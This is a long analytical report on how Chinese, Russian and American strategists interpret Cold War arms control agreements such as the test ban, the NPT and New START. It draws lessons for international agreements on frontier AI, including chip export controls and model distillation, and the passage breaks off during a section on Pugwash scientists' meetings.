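# How Chinese, Russian and American strategists read Cold War arms control, and what follows for agreements on AI

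## Arms control, strategic culture and three bodies of writing

From 1963 onwards the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated a series of agreements about nuclear and other weapons. Some capped the number of missiles, some banned a kind of weapon or test, and others only set up a communications link or set rules for warships that met at sea. China joined few of them. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. By then researchers and officials had begun to study this history to learn how rival governments might agree on limits, or at least precautions, for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

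Strategists in the three countries disagree about what the same Cold War treaties show, including whether agreements with an adversary hold, whom they favour and why a rival signs. In this report, a reading is an account of what a past episode taught. Because readings differ, a proposal that strategists in one country consider ordinary prudence can look like a trap to those in another, and any AI agreement worth having would probably need both countries to sign.

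### What arms control is for

The standard definition of arms control comes from a 1961 book by two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes alongside rival definitions that are now forgotten. Schelling and Halperin started from the observation that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, holding down the cost and risk of competing in arms, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control is cooperation between adversaries towards any of those ends, whether or not it reduces weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, lists the same aims and leaves open whether arms levels fall. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, wrote at about this time that the task was to keep retaliatory forces in equilibrium rather than to eliminate them.

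People who accept the definition can still want different things from a treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, sorts them by what they think causes war. Those who blame arms industries and the military interests around them want disarmament. They plan over decades, so they will accept a small treaty as a first step. Those who blame particular weapons want stability, so they would restrict weapons that reward striking first and leave alone those that can survive an attack. Because they think the danger lies in the weapons themselves, they expect the limits to be permanent. Those who blame particular states want advantage, meaning a treaty that restrains the dangerous state more than others. They see a treaty as a temporary tool and would drop it when it stops helping.

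Each of these positions is reasonable, but each has critics. Disarmament might remove the forces that deter an attack, weapons do not divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising kinds, and nobody agrees on which states are prone to war. Maurer finds the historical record too ambiguous to settle the matter and observes that governments have mostly not tried to settle it, instead signing treaties that served several purposes at once.

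A state can seek advantage from a treaty and still get the other side to sign, because the two sides sometimes win different things or make different bets about the future. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States got a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleships, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger in its own region. In either case, strategists on each side can read the same text and sincerely disagree about who came out ahead. We can therefore compare their readings by asking which of Maurer's three purposes, advantage among them, a strategist credits to his own side and which he suspects in the other.

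These are the agreements whose readings matter most for AI:

| Agreement | Date | What it did | China | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement | 1963 | Direct link between Washington and Moscow | Not a party | In force |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Banned nuclear tests except underground | Never joined | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968; in force 1970 | Confined nuclear weapons to five recognised states, which promised to work towards disarmament | Joined 1992 | In force |
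| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972; in force 1975 | Banned biological weapons, without inspections | Joined 1984 | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | Rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft at close quarters | Not a party | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites per side, later one | Not a party | US withdrew 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Not a party | US withdrew 2019 |
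| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Would ban all nuclear tests | Signed, never ratified | Not in force; Russia revoked its ratification 2023 |
| New START | 2010; in force 2011 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads per side | Not a party | Russia suspended participation 2023; expired February 2026 |

Chinese strategists write about most of the agreements on this list as outsiders, often with suspicion. For Russia and the United States, the newest agreement, New START, is the sorest subject. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that its expiry left the two countries with no bilateral limit on offensive strategic arms for the first time in decades.

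### Stability in numbers

Much of the argument about missile defence depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and a rival strikes first and destroys 90 of them. If the rival has no defence, the remaining ten all get through. No government would knowingly accept the destruction of ten of its cities for whatever it hoped to win, so the strike was pointless even though it was 90 per cent successful. When each of two countries can still retaliate devastatingly after an attack by the other, they are in a condition of mutual vulnerability.

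Now give the rival a defence that can stop ten missiles. Against the full force of 100 it is close to useless, since 90 get through. After a successful first strike it is perfect:

missiles that arrive = survivors − interceptions = 10 − 10 = 0

The defence helps a country far more if it attacks first than if it waits. The country with the 100 missiles can work this out too. In a crisis it has a reason to fire first, while 90 would still land, which strategists call the "use them or lose them" problem. In calmer times it has a reason to build more. With 200 missiles, the same strike leaves 20, of which ten get through, until the rival adds ten more interceptors and the country again has a reason to build. A way out that threatens nobody is to move 30 of the original 100 missiles to submarines that the rival cannot find. Then 37 survive the strike (the 30 at sea and a tenth of the other 70)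 and 27 arrive.

Without this reasoning, it would seem perverse to call accurate missiles and effective defences "destabilising" and submarines full of city-destroying weapons "stabilising". Strategic stability, in this sense, means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more.

Real planners can't be this sure of the numbers. A leader who expects no missiles back and gets two has lost two cities. Kissinger's version of arms control relied on that doubt, since it was meant to make an aggressor less sure of success. The size of the force also matters. With 20 missiles instead of 100, the same 90 per cent strike leaves two, and a defence one-fifth the size is enough to stop them. Whatever its strategists believe about war, a country with a small arsenal has more to fear from a thin defence than a country with a large arsenal does.

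The phrase "strategic stability" also means different things in different capitals. American analysts use it mostly for the kind of calculation described above. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, found that Chinese analysts give more weight to the general state of relations with the United States than to the details of the military balance, and that they often prefer the terms "strategic trust" or "strategic reassurance". Xi Jinping was describing the relationship as a whole when he spoke in November 2026 of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", as Xinhua worded it in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Russian officials' use of the phrase can be closer to the American calculation. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, relays a complaint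 from Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, that Washington ignored Moscow's proposals for preserving strategic stability. Gatilov was worried about spare American capacity to load more warheads and about bombers that the United States could convert back to nuclear use.

### What AI proposals borrow

Many English-language works draw on the nuclear past for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of them, which fall into four groups: the first years of atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, is a frequent model. Other authors adapt the NPT into an "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share the benefits.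 Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium, a physical input that governments can track. One borrows from the INF Treaty the idea that inspectors must be able to tell a permitted system from a forbidden one.

Deterrence theory gets the same treatment. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, each power refrains from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could attack the infrastructure the bid depends on. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the logic is nearly the opposite. Stability would come from each side's ability to cripple the other's project before it succeeds, whereas in the missile example it came from the attacker's inability to disarm the victim. Someone who learned from the Cold War that disarming strikes are the greatest danger might well cite the same history as a reason for alarm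 at the proposal.

Most of the objections Hatz collects concern differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software, private companies build it, it changes faster than institutions do, and no event has affected opinion as Hiroshima did. Chips do not give off radiation, and a thief can copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful because it supplies a vocabulary, offers lessons about what fails, and makes ambitious ideas possible to discuss. I think this reply works better for scholarship than for diplomacy, where a vocabulary helps only as far as the other side is willing to use it.

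One work in Hatz's survey traces the collapse of the Baruch Plan, the best-known failure in this literature, to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. The United States had proposed it in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Hatz searched only for English-language work, so her review mostly leaves out what Chinese and Russian authors make of the nuclear analogy. One hint comes from *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), which reports that Vladimir Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, a comparison that implies Russia should catch up.

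### Strategic culture and its critics

One explanation for such differences is strategic culture, the inherited beliefs about force, rivals and agreements that shape how a country's strategists interpret events. The term dates from Snyder's *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a RAND Corporation study. American planners at the time hoped that a nuclear war might stay limited if both sides showed restraint in their targets and weapons. Snyder argued that Soviet leaders might not show such restraint because the idea clashed with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. He acknowledged that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that doctrine could slowly change, and that the pressures of an actual crisis might matter as much as belief.

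In *Strategic culture as context*, Gray (1999) defines culture more broadly, to include habits of behaviour as well as ideas. He sees it as the context for every decision rather than the cause of particular ones. For example, he argues that Germans cannot help acting as people shaped by German strategic experience, even when circumstances force them to go against their strategic culture's preferences.

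An analyst might, for example, explain a Russian refusal by a Russian culture of distrust, then cite only Russian refusals as evidence of that culture. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard scholar of Chinese strategy, objected that a definition which mixes ideas with behaviour makes the theory circular, and that no evidence could count against it. Gray answered that separating culture from behaviour is like treating a patient's mind and body as unconnected, though he conceded that some early work, including his own, had been "perilously tautological". Both have a point, but an analyst who wants to know whether a refusal would have happened without the culture has to define culture separately from behaviour, as Johnston does.

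In *Caveat Emptor*, Johnston (2023) argues that analysts who follow his approach must test cultural explanations against others, because a country can have a distinctive culture and still act on bureaucratic routine, a leader's personality or an adversary's last move. He also warns of "maximum difference imaging", the habit of assuming that the other side must think in an exotic way. He sees it in American talk of Chinese mastery of deception and long-range planning, and in Chinese talk of American hegemonism and China's own peaceful nature.

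The main alternative to strategic culture as an explanation is interest and relative power. On that view, a state that is behind resists any agreement that would freeze its position, a state that is ahead favors one, and both change position when the balance of power shifts. If strategic culture is the better explanation, their positions should outlast the balance of forces that produced them.

China's refusal to join nuclear limits shows how hard it is to separate the influence of strategic culture from that of relative power. Chinese officials argue from relative power, saying that their arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Gallagher offers a more cultural account. She argues that Chinese leaders value declarations of intent and self-restraint, where Americans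 want numerical limits and detailed verification that others are complying. In her account, progress came when China thought others were moving towards its ideas, not when it caught up in some capability. Writing in 2019, she used this to help explain why China had not yet undertaken a major nuclear build-up. By most outside estimates, its arsenal has since roughly doubled. That does not refute her, because she made Chinese restraint depend on confidence that the United States could not neutralise China's ability to retaliate. But that condition is itself a matter of relative power, and any country with a small arsenal would care about it.

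### Who writes, and what gets into print

The American record is the easiest to use. Archives release officials' memoranda after a few decades, former negotiators publish memoirs, and researchers at think tanks and universities challenge their accounts. Maurer can therefore quote Kissinger telling Richard Nixon in 1969 that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", and can show that the Pentagon's leaders pursued advantage in the ABM talks while the State Department and the arms control agency pursued stability. He has far less evidence for the Soviet side.

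In Russia the main voices are diplomats, officers writing in the military press, scholars at the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, and retired negotiators. Since 2022 Russian law has punished "discrediting" the armed forces, which gives critics of defence policy good reason to be vague, stay silent or live abroad. Accounts of the end of New START show the narrow range of opinion that results, differing more in tone than in conclusion. In state media, Gatilov blamed Washington's "destructive" position. The privately owned business daily Kommersant gave more detail in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026). It reported that Moscow offered to keep the treaty's central limits, that Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and that an unnamed source saw no point in further Russian initiatives.

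Chinese writing comes from officials and state media, the military's own academies, and university experts. One of these experts, Li Bin of Tsinghua University, argues that Americans think about security in terms of threats, while Chinese strategists think in terms of "challenges", including the risk of falling behind in understanding a technology. The Communist Party controls publication, and some of the frankest material circulates only internally, but foreigners overstate how little is public. Gallagher cites the China scholar David Shambaugh's observation that the Chinese military is fairly open in its Chinese-language publications, which American scholars rarely use or translate. Translation also loses some meaning, because the word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security" and translators of Chinese texts on AI have to choose between them. China initiated a shared glossary of nuclear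 terms for the five recognised nuclear powers. Gallagher thinks the glossary is useful but doubts that it addresses the deeper disagreements.

China and Russia look more unanimous than they are because outsiders can read the Americans' private disagreements but only the public conclusions of the Chinese and Russians. Johnston finds at least three strategic cultures competing inside China: one that sees conflict as everywhere and zero-sum, a more conventional one concerned with sovereignty and national interest, and a liberal one that trusts in trade and multilateral institutions. American thinking was never uniform either. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the founding collections on arms control, disagreed with his colleagues when they came to oppose missile defence.

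### When a framing travels

A framing is the way someone presents a risk or a proposal, for example as accident prevention, non-proliferation or a race. It travels when another government adopts it in its own texts, votes or commitments, and backfires when that government cites it as a reason to refuse. Many framings do neither. An approving article by a Beijing professor or a hostile newspaper column shows how someone read a framing, but the framing has not travelled or backfired until officials use it in one of these ways. How far it has travelled depends on the strength of the commitment. Repeating a phrase is a weaker commitment than casting a vote, which is weaker than accepting a limit. It also matters whether the government had self-interested reasons to do the same thing however it was framed.

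A good case for trying the test is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Chinese, Russian and American leaders reaffirmed it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in a text published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). A Soviet-American formula has therefore travelled to China, at the least demanding level. The three governments promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt found no timetable and no arms control commitments. The American idea of formal three-way nuclear talks has not travelled. Whether it has backfired is harder to say, because China's stated objection is to the gap in numbers, which may have nothing to do with how the idea was presented. The declaration does not mention AI.

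## The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. Governments could still build and stockpile bombs and pass them to their allies.

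The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968, dealt with which countries could have nuclear weapons. It recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, including China, which first tested in October 1964.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever" (IAEA Bulletin, *Text of the NPT*, 1985), and not to help other countries make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive or make them. Articles IV and VI set out what they get in return. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties that are able to help to do so. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

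The promises made in return are much looser than the prohibition. In Khlopkov's interview *Roland Timerbaev* (2017), Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, calls Articles IV and VI the treaty's weakest. Mexico wanted Article VI to list practical steps such as a full test ban, and some senior people in Moscow were willing to include a few of them, but the American ambassador to the UN insisted on leaving them out. Article IV doesn't explain how parties should help one another, or whether that help includes equipment for enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Timerbaev says British officials worried about this gap, but the Americans accepted it because they were confident that non-nuclear states would never master the technology.

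### Two superpower readings

American officials presented the treaties as the first successes in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought that as many as eight more countries might soon have them, and Timerbaev recalls that by 1968 specialists on both sides expected 20 to 25. Nine have them today. Comparing that number with the forecasts tends to exaggerate the treaties' effect, because the forecasts record what officials feared, not what would have happened without a treaty. Four of McNamara's eight (China, India, Israel and, for a time, South Africa) did build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, which did not, had American protection. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), the arms control historian James Cameron gives that protection much of the credit, and argues that Washington kept improving its arsenal partly to persuade allies that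 they did not need their own.

Moscow's main worry was Germany. In 1960 the United States had proposed giving NATO a multilateral force, at first five submarines armed with nuclear missiles, and later plans called for crews of mixed nationality. Although the American president would have kept the firing codes, Soviet officials saw a way for West Germans to get near the weapons barely 15 years after the war, as Selezneva (2025) recounts in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. The American negotiator Lawrence Weiler thought that Moscow would not discuss limits on strategic arms until it could stop worrying about Germany. He points out in Arms Control Today's *Lawrence Weiler* that the two governments announced talks on strategic arms on the day they signed the NPT.

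The deal came in late 1966. Washington quietly dropped the multilateral force and gave West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO committee for nuclear planning. Moscow stopped asking for wording that would outlaw "nuclear sharing", under which allied crews train to deliver American bombs in wartime. Selezneva treats the result as joint work by two powers with similar aims, and Timerbaev stresses that the two delegations settled Articles I and II between themselves before the disarmament committee in Geneva was involved. This reading, in which the Soviet Union managed the nuclear order jointly with the United States, is still attractive in Moscow, where many people miss that standing.

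Since 2014, however, Russia has said that nuclear sharing violates the treaty, and Timerbaev agreed. Alberque (2017) replies that American and Soviet drafters chose the words of Articles I and II precisely so that NATO's arrangements would be compatible with them. Cameron's history favours Alberque on what the negotiators understood in 1966, although Selezneva says only that the Soviet Union "allegedly" accepted it. She attributes the later dispute less to the text than to a change in where the weapons were kept. During the Cold War both sides kept nuclear weapons on their allies' soil, but Soviet forces then took theirs home while the American ones stayed. Moscow, which had already complained about NATO's arrangements, began to denounce them. The treaty's vague wording, which had made agreement possible, also left room for this objection.

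### "A huge swindle"

A month after the test ban was signed, Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told a Kenyan delegation that "the Three-Nation Treaty is a huge swindle," in the Wilson Center's translation, *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963). He said the nuclear powers had stopped testing in the air because they already had the data they needed. In his view, the treaty made everything else legitimate, including underground tests, production, stockpiles, transfers to allies and use. He argued that a country without the bomb that signed would give up its right to one, remain open to nuclear blackmail and no longer be able to protest.

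Zhou's best evidence was a list of American officials, from Kennedy and McNamara down to the service chiefs, who had said publicly that the treaty would not stop the United States from making, storing or using nuclear weapons. McNamara also told the Senate that the ban might widen the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The officials were trying to reassure senators and allies, but their arguments gave Beijing reasons to refuse the treaty.

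The formal Chinese statement of 31 July had already called the treaty a "dirty fraud", according to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963). It also made a counter-proposal, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* summarises. China proposed a world summit to agree on prohibiting and destroying all nuclear weapons, starting with the closure of foreign bases, nuclear-free zones, a ban on exports and an end to all tests. American officials called the plan sweeping and unrealistic, and Moscow called it propaganda. The plan suited China, which was about to test a bomb of its own. On the day of that test, 16 October 1964, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) said of the existing nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," and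 promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first.

Moscow resented the word "monopoly." The Soviet government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) called it "profoundly provocative" to put a socialist state on the same footing as imperialist ones. It argued that Soviet weapons already protected the whole socialist camp, and that if Moscow gave its allies nuclear weapons, Washington would give them to West Germany and Japan. The argument is serious, but it is also the one to expect from a government that already has the weapons others want.

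In August 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, had rejected a very similar Western proposal because, he said, it legalised underground tests and so gave the West a one-sided advantage. The CIA's monitors recorded Beijing using this statement against Moscow, and Moscow answering that "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today". A central part of the Chinese reading had therefore been official Soviet policy a year earlier. Khrushchev had since changed what he wanted from Washington, but Soviet strategists can hardly have changed their beliefs about force and rivals that fast.

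### How much of the charge is true

Cameron's account of American motives is close to Zhou's. He argues that the test ban, the NPT and the first strategic arms agreements were tools for containing challenges to American and Soviet dominance. The most relevant challenges here were a nuclear West Germany and the spread of nuclear technology to former colonies. He quotes the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who wrote in the 1970s that these accords served the superpowers' joint interest in keeping "the existing distribution of power". American officials acknowledged this in private. Kennedy's national security adviser called a Chinese bomb the greatest single threat to the status quo. The historian Francis Gavin, on whom Cameron draws, finds that Washington opposed proliferation partly because the bomb helps weak states resist strong ones.

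Beijing also suspected that the test ban was aimed at China. The State Department dismissed the charge of collusion as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Yet American records opened since then show that in July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to sound out Khrushchev on ways to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development. Khrushchev did not pursue the idea. Harriman said afterwards that the Soviet leader expected it to be "a long, long time" before China had a capability of any importance, as Taiwan Today's *Agreement to Disagree* (1963) reported. But when Khrushchev was ready to accept non-proliferation language that would have permitted the multilateral force, Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, accused him of caring more about stopping a Chinese bomb than about keeping West Germany from getting one, according to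 a history published by the Wilson Center.

Zhou was largely right about what the superpowers wanted, but less right about what other countries gained. More than 90 states had signed the test ban by late September 1963, including most of the newly independent ones for which he claimed to speak. They had their own reasons to sign, starting with the fallout from nuclear tests. On the NPT, Cameron relies on work by Matthew Harries, who found that enough non-nuclear states were willing to accept a weak promise of disarmament from the five nuclear-weapon states because they valued a promise that their neighbours would stay unarmed. An unequal treaty can still leave the weaker party better off than no treaty, but whether that party signs depends on how much it minds the inequality. The drafters of Article VI knew this, and Harries describes the article's wording as a way to soften the psychological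 effect of second-class status.

The other difficulty for the Chinese reading is that the NPT gave China the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state. Beijing denounced the treaty for more than two decades, then joined in March 1992 as one of the five states with that status. The simplest explanation is self-interest, since countries tend to attack an arrangement that excludes them and defend it once they are included. That explains the change but not the delay, because China could have joined on the same terms from the start. Chinese leaders had made opposition to superpower monopoly part of their claim to lead the developing world, and reversing their position would have weakened that claim. Distinctively Chinese beliefs may also have mattered, but France, another late arrival that resented the superpowers' arrangement, behaved in much the same way despite being a Western democracy with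 no revolutionary doctrine. It too refused to sign the test ban, became one of the five by testing nuclear weapons, and joined the NPT in 1992.

### From monopoly to superiority

After China joined the NPT, its complaint shifted from which states had nuclear weapons to which had the advantage. The best survey of how Chinese specialists now write about this is *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century* (2021), by the Norwegian researchers Hiim and Trøan, which traces Chinese assessments over roughly the decade to 2021. Their summary of the study, *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (2021), cites the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative military text, as well as articles in the armed forces' newspaper and statements by officials.

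Researchers have found that most Chinese strategists regard American calls for arms control as a trap. In this view, Washington wants to lock in its nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent by demanding transparency, and claim the moral high ground. *The Science of Military Strategy* describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These strategists recognized that American-Russian cuts helped China by lowering the risk of war, but they worried that successful cuts would lead to pressure on China to join.

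Hiim and Trøan report that this scepticism hardened during the decade. It was already strong under Barack Obama, whose talk of a world without nuclear weapons Chinese observers dismissed as hollow, so it did not depend on harsh American rhetoric. It grew under Donald Trump, after the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty and issued a 2019 review of missile defence policy, so American policy also affected it. Published Chinese sources can't settle whether this pattern reflects an inherited suspicion that events keep confirming or a plain calculation by a country whose stockpile, at the time, was in the low 200s against about 3,800 American warheads, since it fits both.

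Dissenters include the Beijing scholar Wu Riqiang, whose argument is discussed with the ABM Treaty below, and Tong Zhao, then at the Carnegie Endowment's centre in Beijing. In Zhao (2020), *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, he wrote that China had benefited from American-Russian arms control without contributing to it. He thought this could not last, and that limits on competition would increasingly suit China itself.

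Hiim and Trøan also noticed that Chinese strategists worry about isolation in arms control forums because it damages the country's image. One way to avoid isolation is to set the agenda. In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office issued the country's first general white paper on arms control since 2005. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads it as a bid to shape the rules. The white paper extends arms control to outer space, cyberspace, AI and the governance of technology, and it challenges American conduct more forcefully than before. One chapter treats non-proliferation together with the peaceful use of science and technology. In NPT terms, Beijing is insisting that anyone who invokes Articles I and II must also honour Article IV.

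### Chips, models and equal rights

American export law is so far the nearest thing to an NPT for AI. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It argued that such chips help the Chinese military develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, plan faster and run autonomous systems, and help the Chinese state commit human rights abuses. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader rule that sorted countries into tiers. About 18 close allies could buy freely, most countries faced caps, and China and Russia were shut out. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

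These controls include a promise by the suppliers not to transfer, like Article I of the NPT, but they have no equivalent of Article IV's right to peaceful nuclear technology or Article VI's commitment to pursue disarmament negotiations. The academic proposals for an "NPT+" at least offer the excluded states a share of the benefits.

Chinese officials describe US export controls in language similar to Zhou's. In October 2022 the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". A year later China's Global AI Governance Initiative declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed exclusive groups that hold others back, and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply of AI. This position is incompatible with an NPT+ that excludes China, and probably with any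 version that a Chinese diplomat would have to defend in Africa. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 made the claim to equal rights more practical by calling for help for developing countries with computing power, data, open-source models and training. Introducing it in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

That argument leads easily to the charge that AI safety itself serves containment, a policy of holding China down. Chinese officials usually say that a government restricting China's access to chips is poorly placed to preach joint responsibility, not that the risks are invented. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, Beijing's account of the meeting included a protest against American restrictions.

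Russian texts make a similar complaint, though Moscow was indignant at the word "monopoly" in 1963. It held a full share of the nuclear monopoly then, whereas it has almost no share of the one in AI. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that nobody should gain a monopoly in AI and that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. In a joint statement of May 2024, Russia and China opposed the use of technological monopoly and coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI.

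The United States can accept all of this and still defend its controls. A government may reasonably refuse to sell a rival the means to improve weapons that might be used against it, and international law doesn't oblige it to sell them. The controls have also had an effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But American officials have sometimes gone beyond the narrow military argument. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said of advanced chips in September 2022 that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Beijing treats that sentence as it treated McNamara's testimony in 1963, as evidence that the United States wants to preserve its lead.

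The controls have since become less like non-proliferation. In 2025 the Trump administration first blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, and then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, while Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits. It is hard to defend a restriction as a safety measure when the government will lift it for a share of the revenue. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and pressed companies not to buy it. They evidently put more weight on not depending on an American supplier than on equal access, which would have been a reason to welcome the chips.

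The argument in 2026 has been about distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026) that three American security agencies had that month accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

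Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, is a worse problem for the nuclear analogy than smuggled chips. Article I works because a warhead or a centrifuge is an object that someone has to hand over. A company that sells access to its model passes on some of the model's ability with every answer, and it can't easily tell which customers are using the answers to train another model. Article IV is ambiguous because peaceful nuclear help can also be military help, and the same ambiguity applies to everything the company sells.

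### Which half travels

China has accepted part of the non-proliferation framing for AI. The same Chinese initiative that demands equal rights also calls on governments to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, while its delegate repeated the demand for equal rights. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN General Assembly that called for both safe AI and wider access for poorer countries, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one. These commitments require very little of their signatories, but they show that Beijing will accept non-proliferation when it means keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups and when something like Article IV comes with it.

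The nonproliferation framing has backfired as a reason to keep advanced AI from states, since Chinese official texts cite monopoly and exclusive groups as grounds for refusal. It is unclear how much of that refusal is due to the framing. China opposes the chip controls because it is their target, and it would oppose them under any name, though its opposition has not kept it out of the 2026 dialogue on AI. Presentation probably matters more to third countries. The European Commission complained about the tiered rule of January 2025 because it left some EU members out of the top group. The NPT had similarly made West European governments wary of joint control by the superpowers.

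China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, which suggests that Beijing might accept a similar treaty on AI if China were among the recognised powers from the beginning. It would then have to explain to the developing countries it courts why equal rights to AI don't extend to the most advanced systems, as it has managed to do with nuclear weapons. Russia would be the most likely to object, since it helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty but might not qualify for the top tier of an AI treaty.

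## Scientists' meetings, from Pugwash to AI safety dialogues

When American officials defended the test ban to senators in 1963, Beijing quoted them against the treaty. Scientists who met their foreign colleagues in private hoped to do better. In the 1960s some American physicists tried to persuade Soviet physicists of the counterintuitive idea that a defence against missiles can make nuclear war more likely. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited such defences. Scientists who now meet to discuss AI have invoked this history, so it matters how much the physicists contributed to the treaty.

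The earlier example of the 100 missiles contains two arguments against missile defence. The crisis argument is that missile defence rewards whichever side shoots first, and the arms-race argument is that it drives the other side to build more missiles. In 1967 the American government more or less accepted the arms-race argument but doubted the crisis argument.

### From Pugwash to Glassboro

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the village in Nova Scotia where the first one met in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto against the arms race. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for that first meeting. The scientists came from both blocs and from non-aligned countries, and they had no official authority, so Pugwash was a Track 2 dialogue before the term existed. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic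 Missile Treaty* (2022), a detailed case study, finds that Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other. The Soviet government at first wanted to use the conferences for propaganda and tried, with mixed success, to dictate what its delegates did there.

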